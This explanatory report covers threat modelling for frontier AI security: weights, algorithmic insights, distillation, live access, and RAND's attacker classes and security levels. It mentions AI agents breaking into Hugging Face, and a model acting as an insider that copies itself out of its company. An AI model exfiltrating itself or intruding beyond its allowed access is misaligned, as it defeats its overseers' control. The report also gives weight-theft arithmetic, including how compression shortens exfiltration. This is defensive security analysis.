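# Threat models for attacks on frontier AI systems and the capabilities they should protect

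## What a threat model for a frontier AI system contains

Threat modelling is a planning method from computer security. Before engineers decide how to defend a system, they write a threat model, which states what they want to protect, who might attack it, how the attack could succeed, what harm would follow and what they are assuming. The Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* sets out four questions for a team: what is it building, what could go wrong, how will it respond and, afterwards, did it do enough?

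Developers of the most capable AI systems have borrowed the method. They use its name both for studying what harm people could do with an AI system and for studying how someone could steal the system or tamper with it.

### Frontier models, weights and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum defines a frontier model as a large machine-learning model that goes beyond the most advanced existing models and can handle a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition fits a model only until a better one arrives. That is no reason to stop protecting the older model, because anyone who steals it still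 gets all its capabilities.

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs are useful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says the weights "represent a model's knowledge". Anyone who has the files containing the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. Anthropic's Claude models are closed-weight, meaning that Anthropic keeps their weights on systems it oversees. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its open-weight model Kimi K3 for anyone to download and change.

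A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to harm on a very large scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* page calls these "capabilities of concern" and gives as examples help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability to act autonomously. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks that call for special treatment: the model adds to the risk more than a search engine would; the harm is severe and widespread, for instance tens of billions of dollars in damage; there is a credible path from the model to that harm, even if an unlikely one; and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. A model that repeats textbook chemistry lacks the first feature, so subject matter alone does not make a capability dangerous. Each developer defines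 the exact line in its own words.

### The five parts, in a hospital

In a threat model for a hospital's patient records, the asset, or thing of value, is the database that holds them. The attacker might be a gang that wants a ransom, or a clerk who wants to read a neighbour's file. The gang's route might be a stolen password and an unpatched server, while the clerk only has to log in. The harm from the gang can be that surgeons are unable to see allergies and blood types, while the harm from the clerk is that one person's illness is exposed. The model also rests on assumptions, for instance that the system administrators are honest and that last night's backup works. These assumptions determine what the model leaves out, so a hospital that assumes all its staff are honest would not consider the clerk.

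*Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises threat modelling around selected data. The analyst first describes the system and the data of interest, then selects the attack vectors, which are the distinct ways an attacker could advance towards the data. Aouad, writing for the software vendor IriusRisk, points out that this approach excludes failures of systems that do not hold the data. In a model of a hospital's data, for example, a breakdown of the parking machines would be left out.

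Practitioners disagree about whether a threat model should include harm. In its work on genomic data from clinics and research laboratories, NIST limits threat modelling to threats against system components and data transfers, and leaves potential consequences to a separate step, risk modelling. That division can work for a hospital, which knows well enough how a leaked medical record affects a patient, but the developer of a frontier model starts out knowing much less about what a leak would do.

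### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify damage to an asset by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the asset. Integrity means only people with permission can change it. Availability means those people can use it when they need it.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, turn these properties round and describe what an attacker gains: the power to read, to write or to withhold. The three Intel researchers then split reading and writing into four grades each, because attacks on AI often get by on partial powers. An attacker may read the whole asset, read part of it, infer its properties from outside, or merely observe when others use it. An attacker may rewrite it freely, make limited changes, influence it through something it depends on, or add material without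 seeing what is already there. (Their paper's word for these powers is "capabilities", a separate matter from what a model can do.)

*Confidentiality.* In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with installing a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. People familiar with the company also told the paper that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. A recorded conversation or a widely readable code base can reveal how a company builds its models even if nobody steals the weights.

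*Integrity.* Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a training dataset drawn from two sources. The attacker controls one source but can make only changes that look innocent, because people inspect the data during labelling. The attacker cannot see the other source. Over the whole dataset, the attacker therefore has only the weakest of the four writing powers, adding data without seeing the rest, which is still enough to poison what the model learns.

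*Availability.* An attacker could delete the weights, or flood the service until customers can no longer reach the model. Users can also lose access unintentionally. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the analysis by Hugging Face's investigators as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported.

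When the concern is a dangerous capability, confidentiality usually matters most. A hospital with good backups can recover from a ransomware attack, but a developer cannot take back a stolen copy of its model's weights, and may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

### Why nobody can lock up a capability

Suppose the hospital trains a model on its patient records. *SAFE-AI*, a guide for defenders from the US non-profit MITRE (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), says that if a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, the defender must assume the model now contains that information and protect the model as if it were the information itself, since clever questioning may extract it. The hospital therefore has to protect both the database and the model, and nobody can identify which of the model's weights hold a particular patient's record.

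A capability is even harder to pin down, because it is something a model does when it runs and has no file of its own. Anyone who has the weights has the capability, and so, to a degree, does anyone with access to the running model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the terms of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, a customer can write any input, read every output, and use the pairs to infer something about the weights without ever obtaining them. The resulting model approximates the original, but protecting the weights alone would not have prevented the extraction.

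The risk also depends on the kind of access an attacker has. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that companies with closed weights can put safeguards around the model, but that those safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once a person holds the weights. Someone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, so a model that is fairly safe behind its developer's interface can be dangerous once stolen.

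A threat model also has to estimate the harm a loss would cause. A hospital can tell what a leak would reveal by reading the column headings of its database, but a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do, and the answer can change after the tests. In its GPT-4 documentation, which Ee and colleagues quote, OpenAI told developers to plan for jumps in capability after release, because new prompting methods and further training can make the same base model more capable. The Frontier Model Forum adds that estimates of extreme AI risk rest mostly on expert judgement, whereas a nuclear engineer could look up how often a component has failed. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect the models they use internally, argues that frontier companies have not matched their security to the capabilities of their most advanced models. It also counts the model itself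 among the possible attackers, as an insider that might try to copy itself outside the company.

### Two exercises under one name

In 2023, Ee and colleagues separated methods that attackers use against a model ("effect on model") from methods that attackers use, with a model's help, against the rest of the world ("effect on world"). At the time, MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dealt almost entirely with the first kind and covered misuse in the world under a single broad entry. Plainer names for the two kinds of threat model are security model, which covers who could obtain or alter the system and how, and misuse model, which covers what harm somebody could do with its capabilities.

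The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which deals with hacking, gives the most detailed published procedure for building a misuse threat model. Analysts begin with a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. They state their assumptions about the tools, skills and money the attack requires, and about whether the attacker is a novice or an experienced state group. They write scenarios that start from the worst outcomes, drawing on precedents such as the NotPetya attack, and specify the attacker, the weakness, the techniques and the likely damage in each. Then they look for bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers lack the skill or labour to continue, and ask whether the AI model would help them past. They also add data on real targets and common weaknesses, link each threat to tests of the AI model's abilities, and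 revise the threat model as attackers change their habits.

Ee and colleagues have doubts about kill chains because real attackers skip stages and return to earlier ones. They prefer ATT&CK, another MITRE catalogue, which in 2023 listed more than 300 techniques under 14 headings in no fixed order. Their objection is a good one for planning a network's defence, but a misuse threat model has the narrower purpose of finding the step where an AI model's help would change the outcome. An ordered chain can show that step even if few attackers follow the chain exactly. The link from threats to tests looks weaker. The Forum's example of a suitable test is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs ordinary software bugs, a task quite different from breaking into a defended network.

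For threats other than hacking, the procedure is looser. In the Frontier Model Forum's general account, analysts start from a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and work back to the help an AI model might give. They also start from a model's known abilities and work forward to possible abuse.

For the security model, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues offer a method that starts from the assets. With existing frameworks, the defender checks whether a particular attack would work on a particular product, and has to re-examine the product for every new attack. Under the Intel method, the defender first lists the AI assets, in eight types that run from training data and weights to test results. For each weakness in the system, whether an ordinary software flaw or one specific to AI, the defender records what it would let an attacker do to which asset. The defender then writes down and justifies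 any assumptions about parts that came from outside, such as a ready-made model whose training nobody in the company saw. The finished record shows which attacks are possible and remains usable when somebody invents a new one. It also traces indirect effects, such as the influence that an attacker who can rewrite the training data has over the model trained on it.

Both exercises have the same five parts, with different contents.

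| Part | Misuse model | Security model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The people and systems that would suffer, such as a power grid | Weights, training data, technical knowledge, access to the model |
| Attacker | Anyone who can use the model | Anyone who can break in, work inside, or extract through the interface |
| Route | The steps of the harmful task, with the model's help at the hard ones | The steps to reading, altering or withholding the asset |
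| Harm | Deaths, economic damage, loss of essential services | Whatever possession or control of the asset makes possible |
| Assumptions | The attacker's skills and other tools; whether safeguards are in place | The honesty of staff; the soundness of suppliers' components |

### Where the asset gets its value

A defender can fill in the harm entry in the last column only after filling in the column beside it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI system. That fits the hospital, whose dataset contains information about patients' lives. For a model that could plan an attack on a power grid, the weights are arguably more critical, and a defender cannot learn this from the list of assets.

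Suppose a developer stores two models on the same servers behind the same controls. One is no more use to an attacker than a search engine. The other could carry out most of a serious cyberattack unaided. The assets are of the same type, and the attackers and routes are identical, so up to this point the two security models match line for line. They part company only over harm, and the difference comes from the misuse model. In rough form:

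expected harm = chance that an attacker obtains the asset × harm that the attacker could then do

The security model supplies the first factor and the misuse model the second. If the chance of theft is one in fifty for both models, and the stronger would enable $10 billion of damage while the weaker would enable none, the stronger accounts for an expected loss of $200 million and the weaker for nothing. (The figures are invented, and leave out commercial value, which is a reason to protect either model.)

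A developer cannot reuse the second factor unchanged from the analysis it made before releasing a model to the public. That analysis may assume safeguards that a thief with the weights can remove, and it may be based on the wrong attacker. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' policies focus on low-skilled actors and generally contain little about skilled, well-funded groups, which are best placed to steal closely guarded weights. Such a group might do far more with the model than a novice could, but it might also gain less from it if its own experts can already do most of what the model does.

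## The assets that carry a model's capabilities

An attacker who wants a frontier model's capabilities can target other assets besides the model's files. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, lists four kinds of critical asset: the models, the research and software that would help someone else build comparable ones, the inputs that an attacker could poison, and the outputs that an attacker could use to distil or reverse-engineer a model. Access to a running model also belongs on the list, because an attacker can use the model's capabilities without having a copy of it.

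| Asset | What the attacker gains | What else the attacker needs | How well a defender can confine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, for good, with removable safeguards | Hardware to run it; its architecture | Fairly well: very large files on known servers |
| Algorithmic insights | Help in building many models | Computing power, data, engineers, time | Poorly: code, documents, conversations and memories all hold them |
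| Outputs | Training material for an imitation | A model to train; a great many queries | Barely, while the developer sells access |
| Live access | Use of the capability until somebody cuts it off | An account or a job inside; often a way past safeguards | Partly: the developer can watch and revoke |
| Training data and code | Influence over future models; some knowledge of how the developer works | A way to make changes unnoticed | Unevenly: much of the data comes from outside |

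### Weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights for two reasons, one about risk and one about feasibility.

The argument from risk is that weights combine everything expensive in a model, namely the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (GPUs are the chips used for training) and reportedly cost $78 million, while Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit) and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, though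 a thief with a single user would probably pay more per word than a busy commercial service.

The second argument, from feasibility, is that a defender has a better chance of protecting weights than any other asset. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and they can remember it when they leave. Weights fill terabytes of storage, and most work with them does not require free access to the full set, so the developer can have staff use the model through interfaces that resist copying. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial sellers, in which case the developer never had sole control of it. The argument does not show that the other assets are worth less to an attacker.

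### How much protection size gives

The bulk of the weights slows a thief who has to send them out over a network:

time to copy = size of the files ÷ rate at which data leaves

Transferring 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the files tenfold, this takes about 2.3 days, which leaves the defender less time to notice.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, and can reach about a quarter of the original size with little loss of quality. A thief can compress them further, because the stolen copy only has to work after the thief has restored it with some additional training.

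Their threat model is narrow. The attacker has already broken into a server that answers users' requests and can read the weights unencrypted. The attacker cannot carry out a disk, and has to hide the data in the model's ordinary traffic to avoid detection. Part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so the theft fails if the defender notices before the end. With a fixed chance *p* of detection each day and a transfer lasting *T* days, the chance of success is

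(1 − *p*)^*T*

Brown and colleagues set *p*, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1%, and call that value highly situational. The effect of compression depends heavily on it. For the 2-terabyte model above, compression cuts the theft from 23 days to 2.3. At a 0.1% daily detection rate, that raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected only from 98% to 99.8%. At 5%, it raises the chance from roughly 30% to 89%. Compression therefore does the most damage to a defender who is reasonably watchful and is counting on having weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the formula leaves out two things that would help the defender: a busier attacker is easier to spot, and compressing the weights takes computing work on the victim's own machines.

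The measurements used two small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Each was compressed, given some additional training, and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The original models store each weight in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits kept per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score afterwards | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
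| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

A model with random weights, given the same additional training as the smaller model, scored 25.6, about what guessing would score, so the compressed files did carry the knowledge. For the smaller model, a tenfold reduction seems to sacrifice little performance. The paper rounds the 14-fold result up to 16-fold, and the model did get worse at predicting ordinary text at that level. The larger model lost 22 points at a similar reduction, but it received only 50 million tokens of additional training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, so these results don't show whether size or training made the difference.

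The headline figures of 100-fold and above have much weaker support. They come from measuring how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, without a full test of what the model could still do. The paper's scenario for a model of GPT-4's size assumes 32-fold compression, which is beyond anything in the table. A frontier developer may also be running a copy that it has already compressed two- or fourfold, and a thief who starts from that copy could not compress it as much further. Nobody has published a measurement on a frontier model, but tenfold is a reasonable planning figure for a cautious defender.

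Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. Because of their size, the weights would then take too long to steal, even if every other control failed and nobody noticed the theft. For copying 2 terabytes to take a year, the limit would have to be about 63 kilobytes a second. Allowing for tenfold compression, it would have to be about 6 kilobytes a second, or roughly a thousand words of plain text. According to the draft, this approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

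A popular public service does not meet that condition. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 3 terabytes a day in total, while their GPT-4-sized model takes up 3.6 terabytes. Such a service sends out as much data as its weights contain in a little over a day. A tight cap suits a model that a company uses only internally, which is the case the draft covers, since the draft allows no outside connections.

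Changing the weights helped less. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark that records when and where a copy originated survived further training, but the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can help identify a model after it is stolen, but it can't recover the model.

### Leaks and thefts on record

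By 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model among the best of its day. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there had been no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025.

The two statements are compatible because the later report treats leakage and theft as separate ways closed weights can get out. In a leak, someone who already has the files passes them on, so no break-in is needed. The developer cannot recall the copies in either case. A defender who reads "no confirmed thefts" as "no losses" would overlook leaks, which have been documented.

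US developers and government agencies published accusations of distillation in 2026, but none that anyone had copied weights. This is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because a victim may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some research indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and intruders have broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email.

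### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The term covers ways of designing and training a model, improving it after its main training, and getting faster or better answers from it in use. It excludes weights, raw datasets and public general knowledge. The report draws on 20 experts, a workshop in May 2025 and a literature search. It does not try to quantify the loss from the theft of a given insight, so its claims about value rest on argument rather than measurement.

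Six properties describe an insight. Suppose a researcher finds that presenting training data in a particular order halves the computing power a model needs.

- **Size.** She can explain the idea in two sentences, so anyone who overhears them has it. A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry off.
- **Access.** Everyone who prepares training runs has to know the order, and each of them is a possible leak.
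- **Medium.** The idea sits in code, in a design document, on slides for executives and in her head. Each place is open to a different kind of attack.
- **Observability.** Outsiders who study the finished model probably cannot detect this trick. They can easily see other innovations, such as a model that reasons at length before it answers.
- **Transferability.** If the order also works for other models and other kinds of data, more attackers will want it.
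- **Shelf life.** The idea keeps its value until something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. That may take weeks or years.

The first four affect how hard the insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how valuable it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

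Someone who steals a model's weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. A stolen insight is useful only once it is built into a new model, but the thief can reuse it in every later generation. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen its core techniques before their publication would not have obtained a model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards far more usable.

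Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who obtained two years' worth of unpublished insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. That reduction is an upper limit, because it assumes the thief can apply every insight and would have found none independently.

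Whether insights or weights are the greater loss depends mainly on who steals them. A group without a large computing cluster can do little with a training recipe except sell it, but may be able to rent enough hardware to run a stolen model. A state with its own data centres and engineers can use both, and might prefer the recipe. However, techniques that improve a finished model are often cheap to apply, so even a small group could use a stolen technique to strengthen a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, without stealing any weights.

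Keeping insights from leaking means restricting people as well as machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, and their experts rated human ones, such as careless conversation and weak personnel procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from amateurs to leading states. A hidden recorder in a conference room, like the one US agents accuse an OpenAI engineer of installing, would be very useful for stealing insights, though nearly useless for stealing weights.

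Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and system only the knowledge the work requires. Basic measures cost little and match good industry practice. Stopping a determined state could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, all of which slow research down. A company might therefore reasonably give its weights strong protection and its insights modest protection. The reverse would not work, because anyone who obtains the weights can learn some of the techniques used to create them.

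### Outputs and distillation

A model's answers are the asset that its developer releases on purpose. To distil the model, an attacker needs large-scale access to it, a second model capable of learning from its answers, and the computing power to train that second model. Brown and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the imitation usually falls well short of the original.

A distilled model can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they imitate. This is plausible, since a competitor that collects answers to coding tasks has no reason to collect refusals too.

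In that statement, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The targets were mainly reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. None of these is a weapons subject, though hacking also requires coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

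OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest distillation attack on the company that it knew of, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

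Those numbers average about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, which is unremarkable for a working programmer. This makes outputs hard to confine, because a per-account limit would have to be so strict to stop such a campaign that it would affect paying customers first. Anthropic says it instead looks for patterns across accounts: coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and thousands of variations on one request aimed at the same narrow skill.

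The US government took the developers' side. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They recommend that developers watch for anomalous use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would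 make the stolen material less useful, but would also mislead any honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspects.

China rejects the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. When TechInformed published its account in February, none of the three companies Anthropic had accused had responded publicly.

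The details warrant caution because the figures come from the developers' own records, and the developers have interests at stake. Anthropic, for example, uses its February statement to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory also contains an impossible chronology. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The error does not refute the main charge, but it makes the advisory less reliable as a record of which models were used to train which.

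It is also unclear how much the campaigns achieved. The number of exchanges indicates how much data was collected, but it is little evidence of how much of a rival's performance came from that data. Distillation is also a normal technique that developers use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. The answer matters little for a threat model, since some of the capability leaves the company either way.

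### Live access

An attacker with a single harmful project may find an account more useful than the weights, because the developer supplies the hardware and keeps the model running. The attacker still has to get access, by taking over an account or working inside the company, and may also have to get past the safeguards.

The developer keeps some control when people use a model through accounts. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A ban can't stop someone who has their own copy of the weights. Even when a ban works, the attacker keeps whatever the model has already explained, and a few good answers could be enough for some projects.

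Internal access is worth more than customer access because staff work with newer models, sometimes with fewer restrictions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says that researchers often evaluate "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards of the public release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running without guardrails, and one was a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who reached such a version would have no safeguards to defeat. Live access can also lead to other assets, since a malicious insider might get a model to hand over its own weights.

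A customer's account, an employee's login and the right to run an unrestricted version deserve separate entries in a threat model, because treating "access" as one asset with one value would miss this difference. Thiergart and colleagues propose vetting people more deeply the closer they come to protected models, and requiring two people to authorise critical operations. Such rules are harder to keep when many people and programs use the model, and internal use is growing fast. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that over six months it had increased a hundredfold the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code.

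### Training data and code

Secrecy matters for these assets too, because the code contains many of the developer's insights and a carefully selected dataset can show how the developer trains its models. But an attacker can also do damage by modifying these assets, which may not require reading anything secret.

Much of the training data comes from sources that outsiders can change before the developer collects it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all external data in an isolated area until it passes automated checks and human review. They concede that the best available methods of detecting malicious content are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and list this as an open question.

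Code is easier to control, because a company can refuse to run anything that it has not tested and cryptographically signed, as the draft requires on the systems that hold the weights. A signature shows only that someone approved the code, so the protection depends on how well the reviewers understood it. They have a lot of code to review, and AI writes a growing share of it. Anthropic says Claude now writes over 80% of its internal code. The developer therefore has to consider changes made by a faulty or compromised model as well as those made by an intruder or an employee. Such changes can be a few lines long, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop them, though it might slow the theft of weights by months.

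## Attackers and the security levels built around them

How much protection these assets need depends on who might attack them. Strong passwords and prompt software updates stop many hobbyists but do little against an intelligence service that can bribe an administrator. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attacking operations into five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) and proposes a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5).

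### Five classes of attack

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind an operation, and by what the attackers have when they start. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable and as OC3 when it spends months on one company.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
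|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
| OC3 (insiders) | An employee, with much less skill | Not specified | Much less | Access to sensitive systems | Disgruntled staff |
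| OC4 | 100, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Attackers in each class can do everything that attackers in the classes below can do. The classes are points on a continuum, so an operation with 300 people and $100 million falls between OC4 and OC5, and a defender has to decide which fits better.

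The budgets cover only one operation each, so they understate states' resources. RAND points out that a state that has already developed a $500,000 tool for breaking into a popular web browser can use it again for much less, so even a low-budget operation might use one. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

### How RAND derived the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, twelve were security specialists from government and industry, and two were experts on insider threats.

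The researchers used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

RAND then scored every vector for every class of attacker from 1 to 5. The scale divides the probability of success into equal steps, from up to 20% for a score of 1 to more than 80% for a score of 5. The experts gave estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores, and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The results are rough summaries of opinion, not calculated averages. The procedure may also have favoured the tentative scores, because they stood unless somebody objected.

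Finally, RAND assigned security measures against each vector to the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. The table below applies this rule to one vector from each category, using RAND's scores.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
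| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Exploiting flaws in the access system's own code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Finding flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |
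| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reading secrets from a machine's emissions or timing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Physical access (7) | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. Measures against it therefore start at SL3, where RAND introduces a programme for detecting insider threats.

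Under the rule, measures begin at SL1 for ten of the 38 vectors, at SL2 for five, at SL3 for 14, at SL4 for eight and at SL5 for only one, military takeover. But RAND's description of SL5 includes much more than protection against that vector, such as a completely isolated network. Attacks on isolated networks already score 2 for OC3, but they score 4 for OC5, and a stronger attacker requires a stronger version of the same defence. The rule shows where a kind of protection should begin, but experts judged how strong it has to become. RAND acknowledges that it developed the levels through repeated consultation and did not follow a strict formula.

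| Level | Goal | Some of the measures that first appear |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely to stop OC1 attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Likely to stop most OC2 attempts | Weights stored only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
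| SL4 | Likely to stop most OC4 operations | Isolated storage, hardware that protects weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. At the top level, RAND states the goal more tentatively and no longer expects a defender to be confident of success.

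A developer can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. If it has excellent network security but leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, an attacker can steal that copy.

### What the scores mean

Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1. If a vector is a way to defeat a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. The score for each class of attacker reflects the member best at that attack. RAND (2024) illustrates the range with attacks on machine-learning software, where an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success and the most capable state more than 80%.

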